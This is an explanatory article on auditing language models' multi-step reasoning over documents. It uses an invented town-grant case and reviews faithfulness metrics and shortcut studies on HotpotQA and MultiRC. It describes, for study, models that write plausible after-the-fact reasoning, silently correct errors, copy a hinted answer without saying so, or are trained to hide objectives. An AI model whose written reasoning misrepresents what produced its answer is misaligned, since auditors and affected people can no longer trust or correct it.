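# Auditing multi-step reasoning over text by language models

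## Answering from text in several steps, and what an audit of the answer asks

Multi-step inference over text means reaching an answer by combining several facts or rules from a document, using one conclusion as a premise for the next. People use language models for this on contracts, case files and medical notes, and the models often write out steps before the answer. An auditor checks the result and also whether the document supports the steps, whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and whether the steps played any part in how the model reached its output. Much of the vocabulary for this kind of audit comes from the simpler task of assigning a single label to a text.

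### From a label to a chain of steps

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. The model answers questions in the same way. An answer is a likely continuation of a question because the training data contain many questions followed by answers, and developers then train the model further on examples of questions and instructions.

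A film reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative should label this one "negative", and the two quoted words are a sufficient reason. Researchers call the reason offered for a model's output a rationale, and they call it extractive when it consists of words selected from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, list what the field expects of an extractive rationale. It should be short and coherent, and it should suffice for the label without the rest of the text. A stricter standard also requires it to be comprehensive, with no supporting evidence left out. "Extraordinarily horrendous" suffices for "negative" but isn't comprehensive, because the refusal to waste more words is also enough to infer the label.

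Words selected from a text can't fully explain an answer that depends on something the text leaves unstated. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give an example from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In the first sentence, a child laughs in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her. In the second, a young mother plays with her daughter. The right label is "neutral", because the first sentence neither establishes the second nor rules it out. Highlighting words can't explain this, but the human-written reason does: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This is a free-text rationale, meaning one that is newly written rather than copied from the input.

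A chain of thought is also free text, but it comes before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked arithmetic problems in the prompt, and large models then wrote their own steps for new problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 16 to 47 percent, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the technique as standard ever since. When Wei and colleagues put the steps after the answer instead, accuracy was about the same as without any steps.

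That is unsurprising, because every token the model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so a step it has already written can affect the answer. But the step may have no effect, since the question and the document are still in the input and the answer may come directly from them. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but acknowledged in the same sentence that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

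Developers used to rely on prompts to make a language model reason in steps. They have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Jurafsky and Martin list reinforcement learning (training by reward) for reasoning among the usual stages that follow initial training on next-word prediction.

### The Aldery grant

Consider an invented town, Aldery, and a short file about one of its residents:

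1. People who have lived in Aldery for at least two years may apply for a grant.
2. Anyone who owes municipal fees is excluded.
3. Mara moved to Aldery in March 2023.
4. She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025.
5. Applications close on 30 June 2025.

May Mara apply on the closing day? She may, and a sound chain of thought runs like this:

> Mara moved to Aldery in March 2023. On 30 June 2025 she has lived there for more than two years, so she meets the residence rule. She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025, so she owes nothing on 30 June and the exclusion does not apply. The answer is yes.

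Even this chain depends on two assumptions that the file doesn't state: that Mara hasn't moved away in between, and that no new fee fell due in June. A lawyer might write both down, but most readers would accept the chain without them. Researchers face the same problem when they annotate chains. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) of ways to score written steps, mentions a statement from a dataset of science questions that a part of something is present in that thing. One team of annotators marked the statement as a necessary step and another did not.

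Now three defective chains, all of which end in "yes". The false-date chain contains a plain error of fact:

> Mara moved to Aldery in March 2021. By 30 June 2025 she will have lived there for more than four years, so she meets the residence rule. She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025, so she owes nothing on 30 June and the exclusion does not apply to her. The answer is yes.

The missing-rule chain has its facts straight but takes no notice of fees:

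> Mara moved to Aldery in March 2023. As of 30 June 2025, she has lived there for more than two years. People who have lived in Aldery for at least two years may apply. Yes.

The after-the-fact chain is word for word the same as the sound chain, but it is defective because of how the model produced it. Suppose the question shares the words "may" and "apply" with sentence 1, and this overlap alone pushed the model to "yes". The model would then have produced plausible reasons for an answer it had already settled on.

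All these procedures give the right answer for the file as it stands, but small changes to the file would expose their defects. If Mara still owed a fee, the right answer would be "no", yet the chain with the missing rule would still reach "yes" with the same wording. The word-matching model would also output "yes" again, with different reasons. If she had moved in March 2024, the same two-year error in the date would change a correct "no" to a "yes".

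### Four questions about one answer

An auditor can therefore check separately whether the answer is right, whether the text supports the facts each step states (grounding), whether each step follows from the premises it uses (validity), and whether the chain reflects what actually produced the answer (faithfulness).

| Chain | Answer right? | Steps grounded? | Steps valid? | Chain faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
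| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
| False-date | Yes | No | Yes | The words cannot settle it |
| Missing-rule | Yes | Yes | No | The words cannot settle it |
| After-the-fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by assumption |

The answer column doesn't distinguish the chains. This is partly because the question is yes/no, so a random guess is right half the time, but the problem also occurs with other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led the language model LaMDA to correct answers on GSM8K, and in two of them the reasoning was wrong and the answer was right by coincidence. The problem is much worse on harder questions. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which invalid chains with correct answers reach 51.8 percent on olympiad-level mathematics. Both figures come from mathematics, so they don't measure how often this happens with contracts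 or grant rules, but they show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct steps.

A step's grounding depends on the document and its validity depends on the other steps, so a step can fail one test and pass the other. Lee and Hockenmaier use the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the document gives 1955 as the year of his death. It is invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, since those premises yield 1955. In the false-date chain, only grounding fails, because someone who had moved to Aldery in March 2021 would have lived there for more than four years.

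The missing-rule chain is more debatable. Its last step follows from sentence 1 alone, but sentence 2 makes an exception, and residence doesn't establish that Mara may apply until something rules the exception out. By that reasoning the step is invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier would probably classify the fault as one of coherence, their category for a step whose preconditions the earlier steps have not supplied. They still count such a step as valid if a reader could eventually deduce it from the document, so the final "yes" could count as valid because sentence 4 resolves the question of the fees. A checker built on that definition and one built on the stricter definition would disagree about this chain even if both worked correctly.

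Unlike the other properties, faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone. If the model really worked from 2021, the false-date chain is a faithful record of a mistake. But the model might have used the correct date and written the wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as silent error correction. For example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then adds up the perimeter with the correct value, 13, and never mentions the change.

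Barez and colleagues also break the faithfulness of a chain into four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant. The step "she owes nothing" fails this condition if someone could swap it for its opposite and the output would still be "yes". The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on something else, such as overlapping words. The chain must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical factor, though not every internal operation. Finally, the steps should meet the ordinary standards of correct reasoning. This last condition fits awkwardly with the others because a chain can accurately record bad reasoning, and the paper itself softens the requirement.

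### Convincing is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a rationale's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. The after-the-fact chain is highly plausible but not faithful.

A rationale can also look wrong and still be faithful. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) describes a favourable film review with two sets of highlighted words, one that matches what a person would pick and one that looks irrelevant. Both may be faithful, because a model can rely on cues that make little sense, and a rationale that looks wrong is useful when it exposes them.

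Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the rationale beside it, and takes that rationale for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case here. Human ratings measure plausibility and can't establish faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by reading a rationale wouldn't need the rationale.

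A rationale can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. This seems to rule out helpfulness as a test of faithfulness, though it may still be useful for other purposes.

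They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A rationale simplifies the process it describes, so it will depart from that process somewhere, and a determined critic can always find the place. It is more practical to ask whether the rationale is faithful enough for a given use on a given kind of task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees. The invented example uses a flat "yes" or "no" in the table's last column for convenience.

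The word "faithfulness" causes confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier find that in work on written steps it most often means consistency with the document and the earlier steps, which amounts to grounding and validity together. In that sense the after-the-fact chain is entirely faithful. An auditor who reads that a system's chains scored well on "faithfulness" therefore has to find out which property the score measures.

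The mix-up also affects methods and safety arguments. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what they claimed about it. In 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or the safety argument relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so, but that sample is too small to support much of a comparison.

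### Who is asking

These questions serve accountability, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office or an ombudsman. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Aldery, the actor is the municipal office that uses the model, not the model. Publishing the chain of thought wouldn't fulfil the office's duty. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

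Bovens wrote about public officials, but the framework makes it easier to see who needs what. Mara needs the right answer first. If the office turns her down, she needs grounded and valid steps, because those are what she can contest. She knows when she moved and would spot a false date at once; a missing rule is harder, since she has to know that the rule exists. Whether the chain is faithful matters less to her, so long as the office stands behind the written reasons and they hold up. That changes if she suspects that her surname or her street counted against her. Then faithfulness is the question she most needs answered, and a single letter of refusal gives her no means of testing it. (What the law obliges the office to tell her is a separate matter.)

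Mara's case alone is less useful to a regulator, which needs to know whether the answers are right and the steps valid across thousands of applicants, including those who do owe fees. The steps matter because a missing rule leads to wrong answers in cases where that rule would change the outcome. If the office cites the written chains as proof that no forbidden factor plays a part, the regulator also needs evidence that the chains are faithful. Unlike Mara, it may be able to demand tests, such as running the same file under a different surname.

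The developer needs all four answers, most of all the one about faithfulness, because repairs depend on it. Wiegreffe and colleagues name debugging, safety checks before release and the search for hidden bias as purposes that require faithful rationales. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the chain would look for a detection failure and leave the faulty classification unfixed. The false-date chain could mislead a developer in the same way. They might spend a month improving how the model reads dates, even though the date never affected the answer.

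## Why a chain of steps is harder to audit than a single label

### The audit that works for a label

When a model assigns one label to a text, there is a fairly good way to check the rationale. Delete the rationale and see whether the model loses confidence in the label. Then put the rationale back, delete everything else, and see whether the confidence survives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, turned both checks into scores:

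> comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the rationale)
>
> sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | rationale alone)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good, but confusingly, so is a low sufficiency score, because it means that removing the rest of the text lowered p only a little.

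Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.96 for the review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" (the numbers are invented). It gives 0.95 from those two words alone, so sufficiency is 0.01, which is excellent. It still gives 0.90 without them, so comprehensiveness is 0.06, which is poor. The probability stays high because the reviewer's refusal to waste more words on the film is still in the text. If the rationale also included that refusal, deleting both phrases might lower the probability to 0.40 and raise comprehensiveness to 0.56.

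On real film reviews, the scores can at least distinguish a rationale chosen by estimated importance from a random one. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words with LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by running the model on many altered copies of the text. Averaged over rationales of several lengths, LIME's words scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, against 0.058 for random words, and 0.093 for sufficiency, against 0.330. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim these metrics are the best possible, and they call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

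Sufficiency has known weaknesses even here. A rationale on its own is often a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may make the model behave oddly. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe a model that was more confident of a positive label when given only the fragment "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full text. They argue that the sufficiency score measures how much the surrounding words change the prediction, and rename it "contextual impact".

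They also tested the usual interpretation of the score, that a low score means an informative rationale, on four small models. If that were right, the models should have done best on low-scoring texts, but where there was a clear pattern, they did better on high-scoring ones. In one task, a BERT model trained to attend to the rationales had an accuracy 62 percentage points higher on the top-scoring tenth of texts than on the bottom tenth. Some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated, since it starts from the probability of the correct label and can be large only when the model already favours that label.

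A model's default output can distort the scores too. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, studied a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is empty. The model predicted "no attack" even from an empty input, so the empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by rescaling both scores against the model's output for an empty text.

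Developers can avoid much of this by building the system differently. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) use one model to score the words of a text and select an extract, then train a separate classifier on the extracts alone. In this select-then-predict pipeline, the classifier can use only the words in the extract. With 30 percent of the words of a film review, the pipeline nearly matched a model that read the whole review (F1, a common accuracy score, was 0.94 against 0.95).

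Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover why the first model selected those words or how the classifier used them. This hardly matters for a film review, because it's obvious how "extraordinarily horrendous" leads to "negative". But for the grant in Aldery, an auditor mostly wants to know how the model used the words.

Labels aren't always this easy. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) quote part of a review that praises the actors for several sentences and then concludes that the film "ultimately fails". Their model had to base its label on a single sentence. Without guidance on which sentence to choose, it labeled only 61 percent of film reviews correctly, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary model.

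### What breaks in Aldery

Every sentence in Mara's file helps justify the answer "yes". Sentences 1, 3 and 5 establish her residence on the closing day, and sentences 2 and 4 deal with the fees. The rationale is therefore the whole file. It gets a perfect sufficiency score because there is nothing else to delete, but the auditor learns nothing from it. Highlighting words also can't show the intermediate conclusions, that she meets the residence rule and that the exclusion doesn't apply, because they appear nowhere in the file. A model that misread 2023 as 2021 could have exactly the same highlights as one that read the date correctly.

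Deleting sentences can also give misleading results. A careful reader who answers the question without sentence 4 can't tell whether Mara owes anything, so "yes" becomes doubtful. Without sentence 2, the answer is a confident "yes" because there is no exclusion to consider, and it stays "yes" if sentence 4 is deleted too. So sentence 4 matters only if sentence 2 is present, and sentence 2 looks irrelevant when deleted by itself, although it is the rule that an auditor most wants the model to have checked.

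Some evidence suggests that this difference between tasks is general. Carton and colleagues removed random words from human-marked rationales and measured the change in sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using a version of sufficiency in which higher is better. If the marked words are redundant, those that remain should still be enough for the label, so sufficiency falls slowly. Comprehensiveness falls fast, because each word put back among the unmarked text supports the label by itself. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency falls fast, because the rationale fails once a few words are missing, and comprehensiveness falls slowly, because those few words don't support the label without the rest.

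The rationales were redundant in three classification tasks, two on film reviews and one on personal attacks. Carton and colleagues found relatively high dependence in three other tasks, which compare a document with a question or claim. I think this holds for only two of those three, as explained next.

For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both scores fell fast, which by the paper's own criteria indicates brevity rather than dependence. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that six datasets are also too few to separate the effect of the task type from that of the annotators' instructions.

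People show a similar difference. Jain and colleagues gave readers only the human-marked evidence for 100 film reviews and for 100 items from MultiRC, a set of comprehension questions that each need several sentences. The readers got 99 percent of the reviews and 87 percent of the MultiRC items right. With a random continuous excerpt, they got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the MultiRC items right. With the pipeline's best extracts, they got 92 and 69 percent, so on MultiRC the extracts were barely more useful than random ones.

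A model can match the accuracy of other models on questions meant to require several sentences without combining any. One MultiRC question asks what people see when they see lightning. Answering it requires both a sentence about the discharge of electrons and the one that follows, "This is what we see as lightning". Glockner and colleagues found that models restricted to one sentence reached 67 to 69 percent accuracy on MultiRC, compared with 68 percent for a model that read the whole text and 57 percent for always giving the more common answer. When they let a model select two sentences and trained it to select those marked as evidence, it both answered correctly and selected a complete set of marked sentences in only 7 percent of cases.

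The scores for single labels do not reveal this difficulty. For a BERT-based model on MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues report 0.213 for comprehensiveness and −0.079 for sufficiency, using the words LIME selected. Both scores are better than those on film reviews, although the model was far less accurate on MultiRC.

An auditor of written steps also has no single correct chain to compare them with. The sound chain for Mara has two halves, one on residence and one on fees. If each half has three steps that must stay in order, they can be interleaved in 20 equally sound ways. Another chain might add two years to the date of her move and check that the result falls before the closing day. Nobody can list every acceptable chain, though annotators can sometimes list the alternatives for marked sentences. For example, Glockner and colleagues show a claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages that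 either of two sentences supports.

Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing to inspect. Every fact in the missing-rule chain is in the file, so an auditor who checks them one by one will find no errors. To notice the missing exclusion, the auditor has to work out from the file which rules apply, which means redoing much of the task. That takes a minute for five sentences, but for a long contract it may be the work the office hoped to avoid by using a model.

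### Why select-then-predict pipelines struggled

If extracts can't contain the intermediate conclusions, a developer could have the first model write a rationale and the second model answer from it. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with T5, a fairly small language model, on the dataset of sentence pairs that includes the woman and the child in the swing, and on two versions of a set of everyday-knowledge questions. The first model was trained to write explanations from the questions, without being given the right answers. The second model received the explanation but not the question. For the everyday-knowledge questions, it also received the answer choices.

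This worked badly on the everyday questions, partly because it is hard to write a reason for an answer before choosing the answer. On the version with three answer choices, the second model was right 85 percent of the time with explanations written by people. It was right 53 percent of the time with the first model's explanations, and 62 percent with explanations from a model that had learned to produce the answer and the explanation together. On the sentence pairs, which had far more training data for each label, the same comparison gave 89 and 91 percent.

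The human-written explanations weren't always sufficient on their own either. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the explanation was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This adds to the question but can't replace it. When Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the second model the question, accuracy rose by 6 points on the three-choice version and by 12 points on a version with five choices. It rose by only 1 point on the sentence pairs, probably because the annotators for those were told to write self-contained explanations.

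Giving the second model the original question and document could fix this, but the model could then ignore the rationale, and the pipeline would no longer guarantee which text informed the answer. A chain of thought has the same weakness, since the document stays in the input. The accuracy figures come from small models and everyday knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a contract. The trade-off applies to models of any size, however, because the guarantee requires withholding all other text.

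### The arithmetic of ten steps

If each step in a chain is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, all the steps in a ten-step chain are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The same calculation applies to a step checker, meaning a person, model or program that judges single steps. A checker that wrongly flags 5 percent of good steps will flag at least one step in about 40 percent of sound ten-step chains. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent of those chains, it could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of good steps.

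Suppose the checker also catches four out of five bad steps. The table compares 1,000 single labels with 1,000 ten-step chains under these assumptions.

| Out of 1,000 | Single labels | Ten-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 950 | 599 |
| Sound but flagged | 48 | 240 |
| Faulty but passed | 10 | 42 |
| Faulty share of those passed | 1% | 10% |

The table is generous to the checker, because it counts a faulty chain as caught even if the checker flagged the wrong step.

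Checking each step on its own may not be enough, because a step can be fine alone but wrong given an earlier one. Ten steps have 45 possible pairwise dependencies (10 × 9 / 2). A step can also depend on several earlier steps together, as Mara's "yes" depends on both the residence conclusion and the fee conclusion. The last of ten steps could rest on any of 511 combinations of the nine before it. Most chains use only a few of these links, but the text doesn't always make clear which.

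Independence here means that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Without that assumption, the share of entirely correct chains could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no chain contains two errors, to 95 percent, if all the errors fall in the same chains. Errors seem likely to cluster in practice, because a model that misreads a year will probably use the wrong year again, and some documents are harder than others. The 60 percent figure may therefore be too low.

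The 60 percent is the share of chains without errors, and it equals the share of right answers only if every wrong step makes the answer wrong. This isn't true of models that correct themselves, like the one that wrote 16 for the side of a triangle and then used 13. Their steps aren't independent either, because a correction can only follow an error. Suppose a model corrected half of its errors without saying so, and any uncorrected error made the answer wrong. About 78 percent of its answers would be right (0.975¹⁰), but still only 60 percent of its chains would be free of errors. Nearly one chain in five would have a right answer and a wrong step.

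### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Even if every step in a chain is correct, the chain may not describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues treat a faithful chain as a simplified but correct causal model of the computation, and set four conditions for it: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

The test for **causal relevance**, which swaps a step for its opposite, is too strict when either of two reasons is enough for the answer. Suppose the file said that Mara moved in March 2024 and still owes a fee. The right answer would then be "no" for both reasons, and reversing only one would leave it at "no". Both steps would fail the test, although a careful model might have used both. Barez and colleagues also warn that the model might never have written the altered chain itself, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the step mattered. Kamp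 and colleagues' broken sentences raise the same problem.

The after-the-fact chain fails the condition of **causal dependence**. Barez and colleagues imagine that the triangle problem includes a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model might work through the problem correctly, then copy 32 from the hint as its answer without saying so. The earlier steps would be correct, but the answer wouldn't depend on them.

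**Completeness**, the disclosure of every critical factor, lets a reader use the chain to predict the model's behaviour. For Aldery, a practical test is whether someone could predict from Mara's chain what the model would answer for a neighbour with an unpaid fee. From the missing-rule chain, a reader would clearly predict "yes". If the model answers "no" because of the fee, the chain has left out a critical factor.

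**Soundness**, the requirement that the reasoning be correct, is the condition that seems out of place. Suppose a model ignores the fee rule and writes the missing-rule chain, which accurately reports what it did. That chain is about as useful to an auditor as a chain can be, but it would count as unfaithful if soundness were a condition. A faithfulness score that included soundness would also rise whenever a model reasoned better, even if its chains described its reasoning no more accurately.

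The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It says that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but a paragraph later it calls all four conditions jointly necessary. It keeps soundness because people sometimes want a model whose reasoning is both correct and easy to follow. That is a sensible thing to want from a model, but it isn't a property of the report. The paper's short definition leaves soundness out and says that a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

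The phrase "correctly describes" suggests a better fourth condition, which could be called accuracy. Barez and colleagues list silent error correction as a failure of soundness, among other conditions. But the model that wrote 16 and used 13 got the sum right. Its fault was writing a different value from the one it used, and accuracy covers that without requiring the reasoning itself to be good. Soundness still belongs in the audit, under validity.

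### What has to be measured

Barez and colleagues report that some researchers think chains are more trustworthy than this suggests, at least on hard tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, the written steps must contribute to the answer. This argument is good where its premise holds. But some models improve when they produce meaningless filler such as dots before answering, and models trained on corrupted steps can do about as well as models trained on correct ones. So the steps may help by giving the model more room to compute, regardless of their content. A current model can probably answer Mara's question without any steps, but it may need them for a contract with dozens of cross-references, and no general argument can establish which questions require them.

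Another objection is that we shouldn't demand faithfulness from models, since people rationalise their decisions too. Barez and colleagues reply that people's accounts in critical fields are cross-examined against documents, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that inspectors may examine the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first reply is the strongest for an office like Aldery's, but it supports checking the steps against the file more than demanding faithfulness.

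The arithmetic also depends on assumed values, namely the 95 percent figure and the rates at which errors cluster and models repair them. To estimate how often a model reaches the right answer without the evidence it needed, researchers need questions for which someone has already recorded that evidence.

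## Question-answering tests that record the supporting facts

### HotpotQA and its evidence labels

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, each with a record of the sentences that justify the answer. One question asks which band a member of Mother Love Bone, who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, had belonged to earlier. Answering it takes two steps of inference, which researchers call hops. The first uses one paragraph to identify the musician as Andrew Wood, and the second uses another paragraph to find that Wood was the lead singer of Malfunkshun.

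Crowd workers wrote the questions. In most cases, a worker saw the opening paragraphs of two linked Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that determined the answer, which are the supporting facts. The Malfunkshun question has five. Questions written this way are called bridge questions because an intermediate entity connects the two paragraphs. About a fifth of the questions are instead comparisons, such as whether two bands come from the same country.

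In the main version of the test, a model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the ones the worker used, and the other eight are distractors that a search program picked because they share words with the question. The model must answer the question and mark the supporting facts. Yang and colleagues wanted these marks to show how well a system could explain its answers. A model that gave the correct answer and marked the correct sentences would seem to have based its answer on those sentences.

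The marks and the answer each get an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the output is correct) with recall (how much of the correct material is in the output). A joint score then multiplies the two results for each question:

> joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
>
> joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
>
> joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

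Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun" and marks four sentences, three of which are among the five supporting facts. Its answer is perfect, its evidence has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, and the joint F1 is 0.67. A stricter measure, exact match, gives credit only if the answer and the set of sentences both match the worker's exactly.

The first baseline model scored 59 out of 100 on answers, 67 on supporting sentences and 41 on the two combined. People scored 91 on answers and 83 combined, but their answer and supporting sentences exactly matched another worker's only 52 percent of the time, so the labels are partly a matter of opinion.

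A bigger problem with the joint score is that it measures whether a model found the answer and the evidence, but not whether it used the evidence to reach the answer. A model could find the two separately and still score well.

### Right answers from a single paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that couldn't combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, an early language model, to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, propose an answer from each, and score how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model scored 67.1 F1, when the best model on the public ranking had 69.8.

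One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then that the bonobo was formerly called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without learning which animal the reserve protects. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the inference the test was meant to require.

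People can use these shortcuts too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two paragraphs each question was based on. The researchers also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors offered no other plausible answer. Another 26 contained redundant clues, such as a long description of a company's founder when the company had only one. Eight were simple questions from the start, and the remaining four had faulty labels.

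Yang and colleagues had found only 6 questions in 100 that one paragraph could answer. Weak distractors explain much of the difference, since the original count covered only the two relevant paragraphs, but not all of it, because the redundant and simple questions already make up 34 of the 100.

Harder distractors were only a partial remedy. When the researchers picked distractors that the single-paragraph model rated as promising, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on similar distractors, its score recovered to 60.1, although it still could not connect paragraphs.

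These results show that a model can do well on HotpotQA without multi-step inference, but not that the other models on the ranking did so. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested a model much like the original baseline by adding documents that would mislead it only if it skipped the multi-step inference.

One of Jiang and Bansal's questions asks what the IFFHS, a football organisation, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", and a model can find it by looking for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" without working out who the father is. Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph containing the answer, then changed "Goalkeeper" to "Defender" in the copy and replaced the father's name with the title of an unrelated article. The copy contains the keywords but isn't about Schmeichel's father, so the original answer remains the only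 correct one. They checked 50 altered examples and found no contradictions.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with and without four such copies among the ten documents.

| Training of the baseline | Ordinary test | With false documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 42.3 | 26.7 |
| Answers and supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Answers, plus false documents | 41.6 | 37.7 |
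| Answers, supporting facts and false documents | 45.1 | 44.7 |

The false documents did mislead the answers-only model. On 96.3 percent of the questions it got right before the change and wrong after it, its new answer overlapped a false document. A model that learned to mark the supporting facts was harder to mislead, so the facts are useful here for training rather than for auditing.

It's less clear whether the models in the last two rows learned to connect the paragraphs or to recognise the false documents by some other sign. One such sign was a title that appears nowhere else in the context. The researchers removed it by adding the genuine document with the same title, but they can't have removed every such sign.

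### Asking for each hop separately

If a model reached an answer in two hops, it should be able to answer a question about each hop. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions each, had people verify them, and tested three leading models. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A model correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film it was, it gave *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

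The models had at least one sub-answer marked wrong on 50 to 60 percent of the questions they answered correctly. Some of these sub-answers differed from the reference only in wording, and a looser standard lowers the range to 38 to 49 percent.

Even the lower range probably overstates the use of shortcuts. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and contains the words that a shortcut would rely on, so a model that answers the full question but fails the second sub-question more likely failed because of the new wording. A wrong first answer and a right second one, as with the Schwarzenegger film, is stronger evidence of a shortcut. In the results that Tang and colleagues report, that pattern accounts for 22 to 25 percent of the correct answers to full questions under the looser standard. The test also can't rule out a shortcut when a model gets both sub-questions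 right, because the model may have ignored the first hop when answering the full question.

### The test for disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, devised a test for disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles each supporting fact without using the others. The test works on any model and any dataset with labelled supporting facts. In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. A model should find the year, 1947, and use it to find India. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent at a given time, the model can pick India without finding out when the Cold War began.

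For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test works like this:

1. Remove the paragraph about India, but keep the one about the Cold War and all the distractors. Run the model and record its answer, its confidence and the supporting facts it marks.
2. Put India back, remove the Cold War paragraph, and run the model again.
3. Combine the two outputs mechanically. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence, and pool the marked facts.
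4. Score the combination as if it were a normal output.

The model never received both paragraphs together, so it can't have connected them. If the combination still passes, the question didn't require this model to connect them. With more than two supporting facts, the researchers try every division into two groups (three divisions for three facts, seven for four), and one success is enough. For each question, they count the lower of the normal score and the combined score, so a combination gets no credit for a question the model normally gets wrong.

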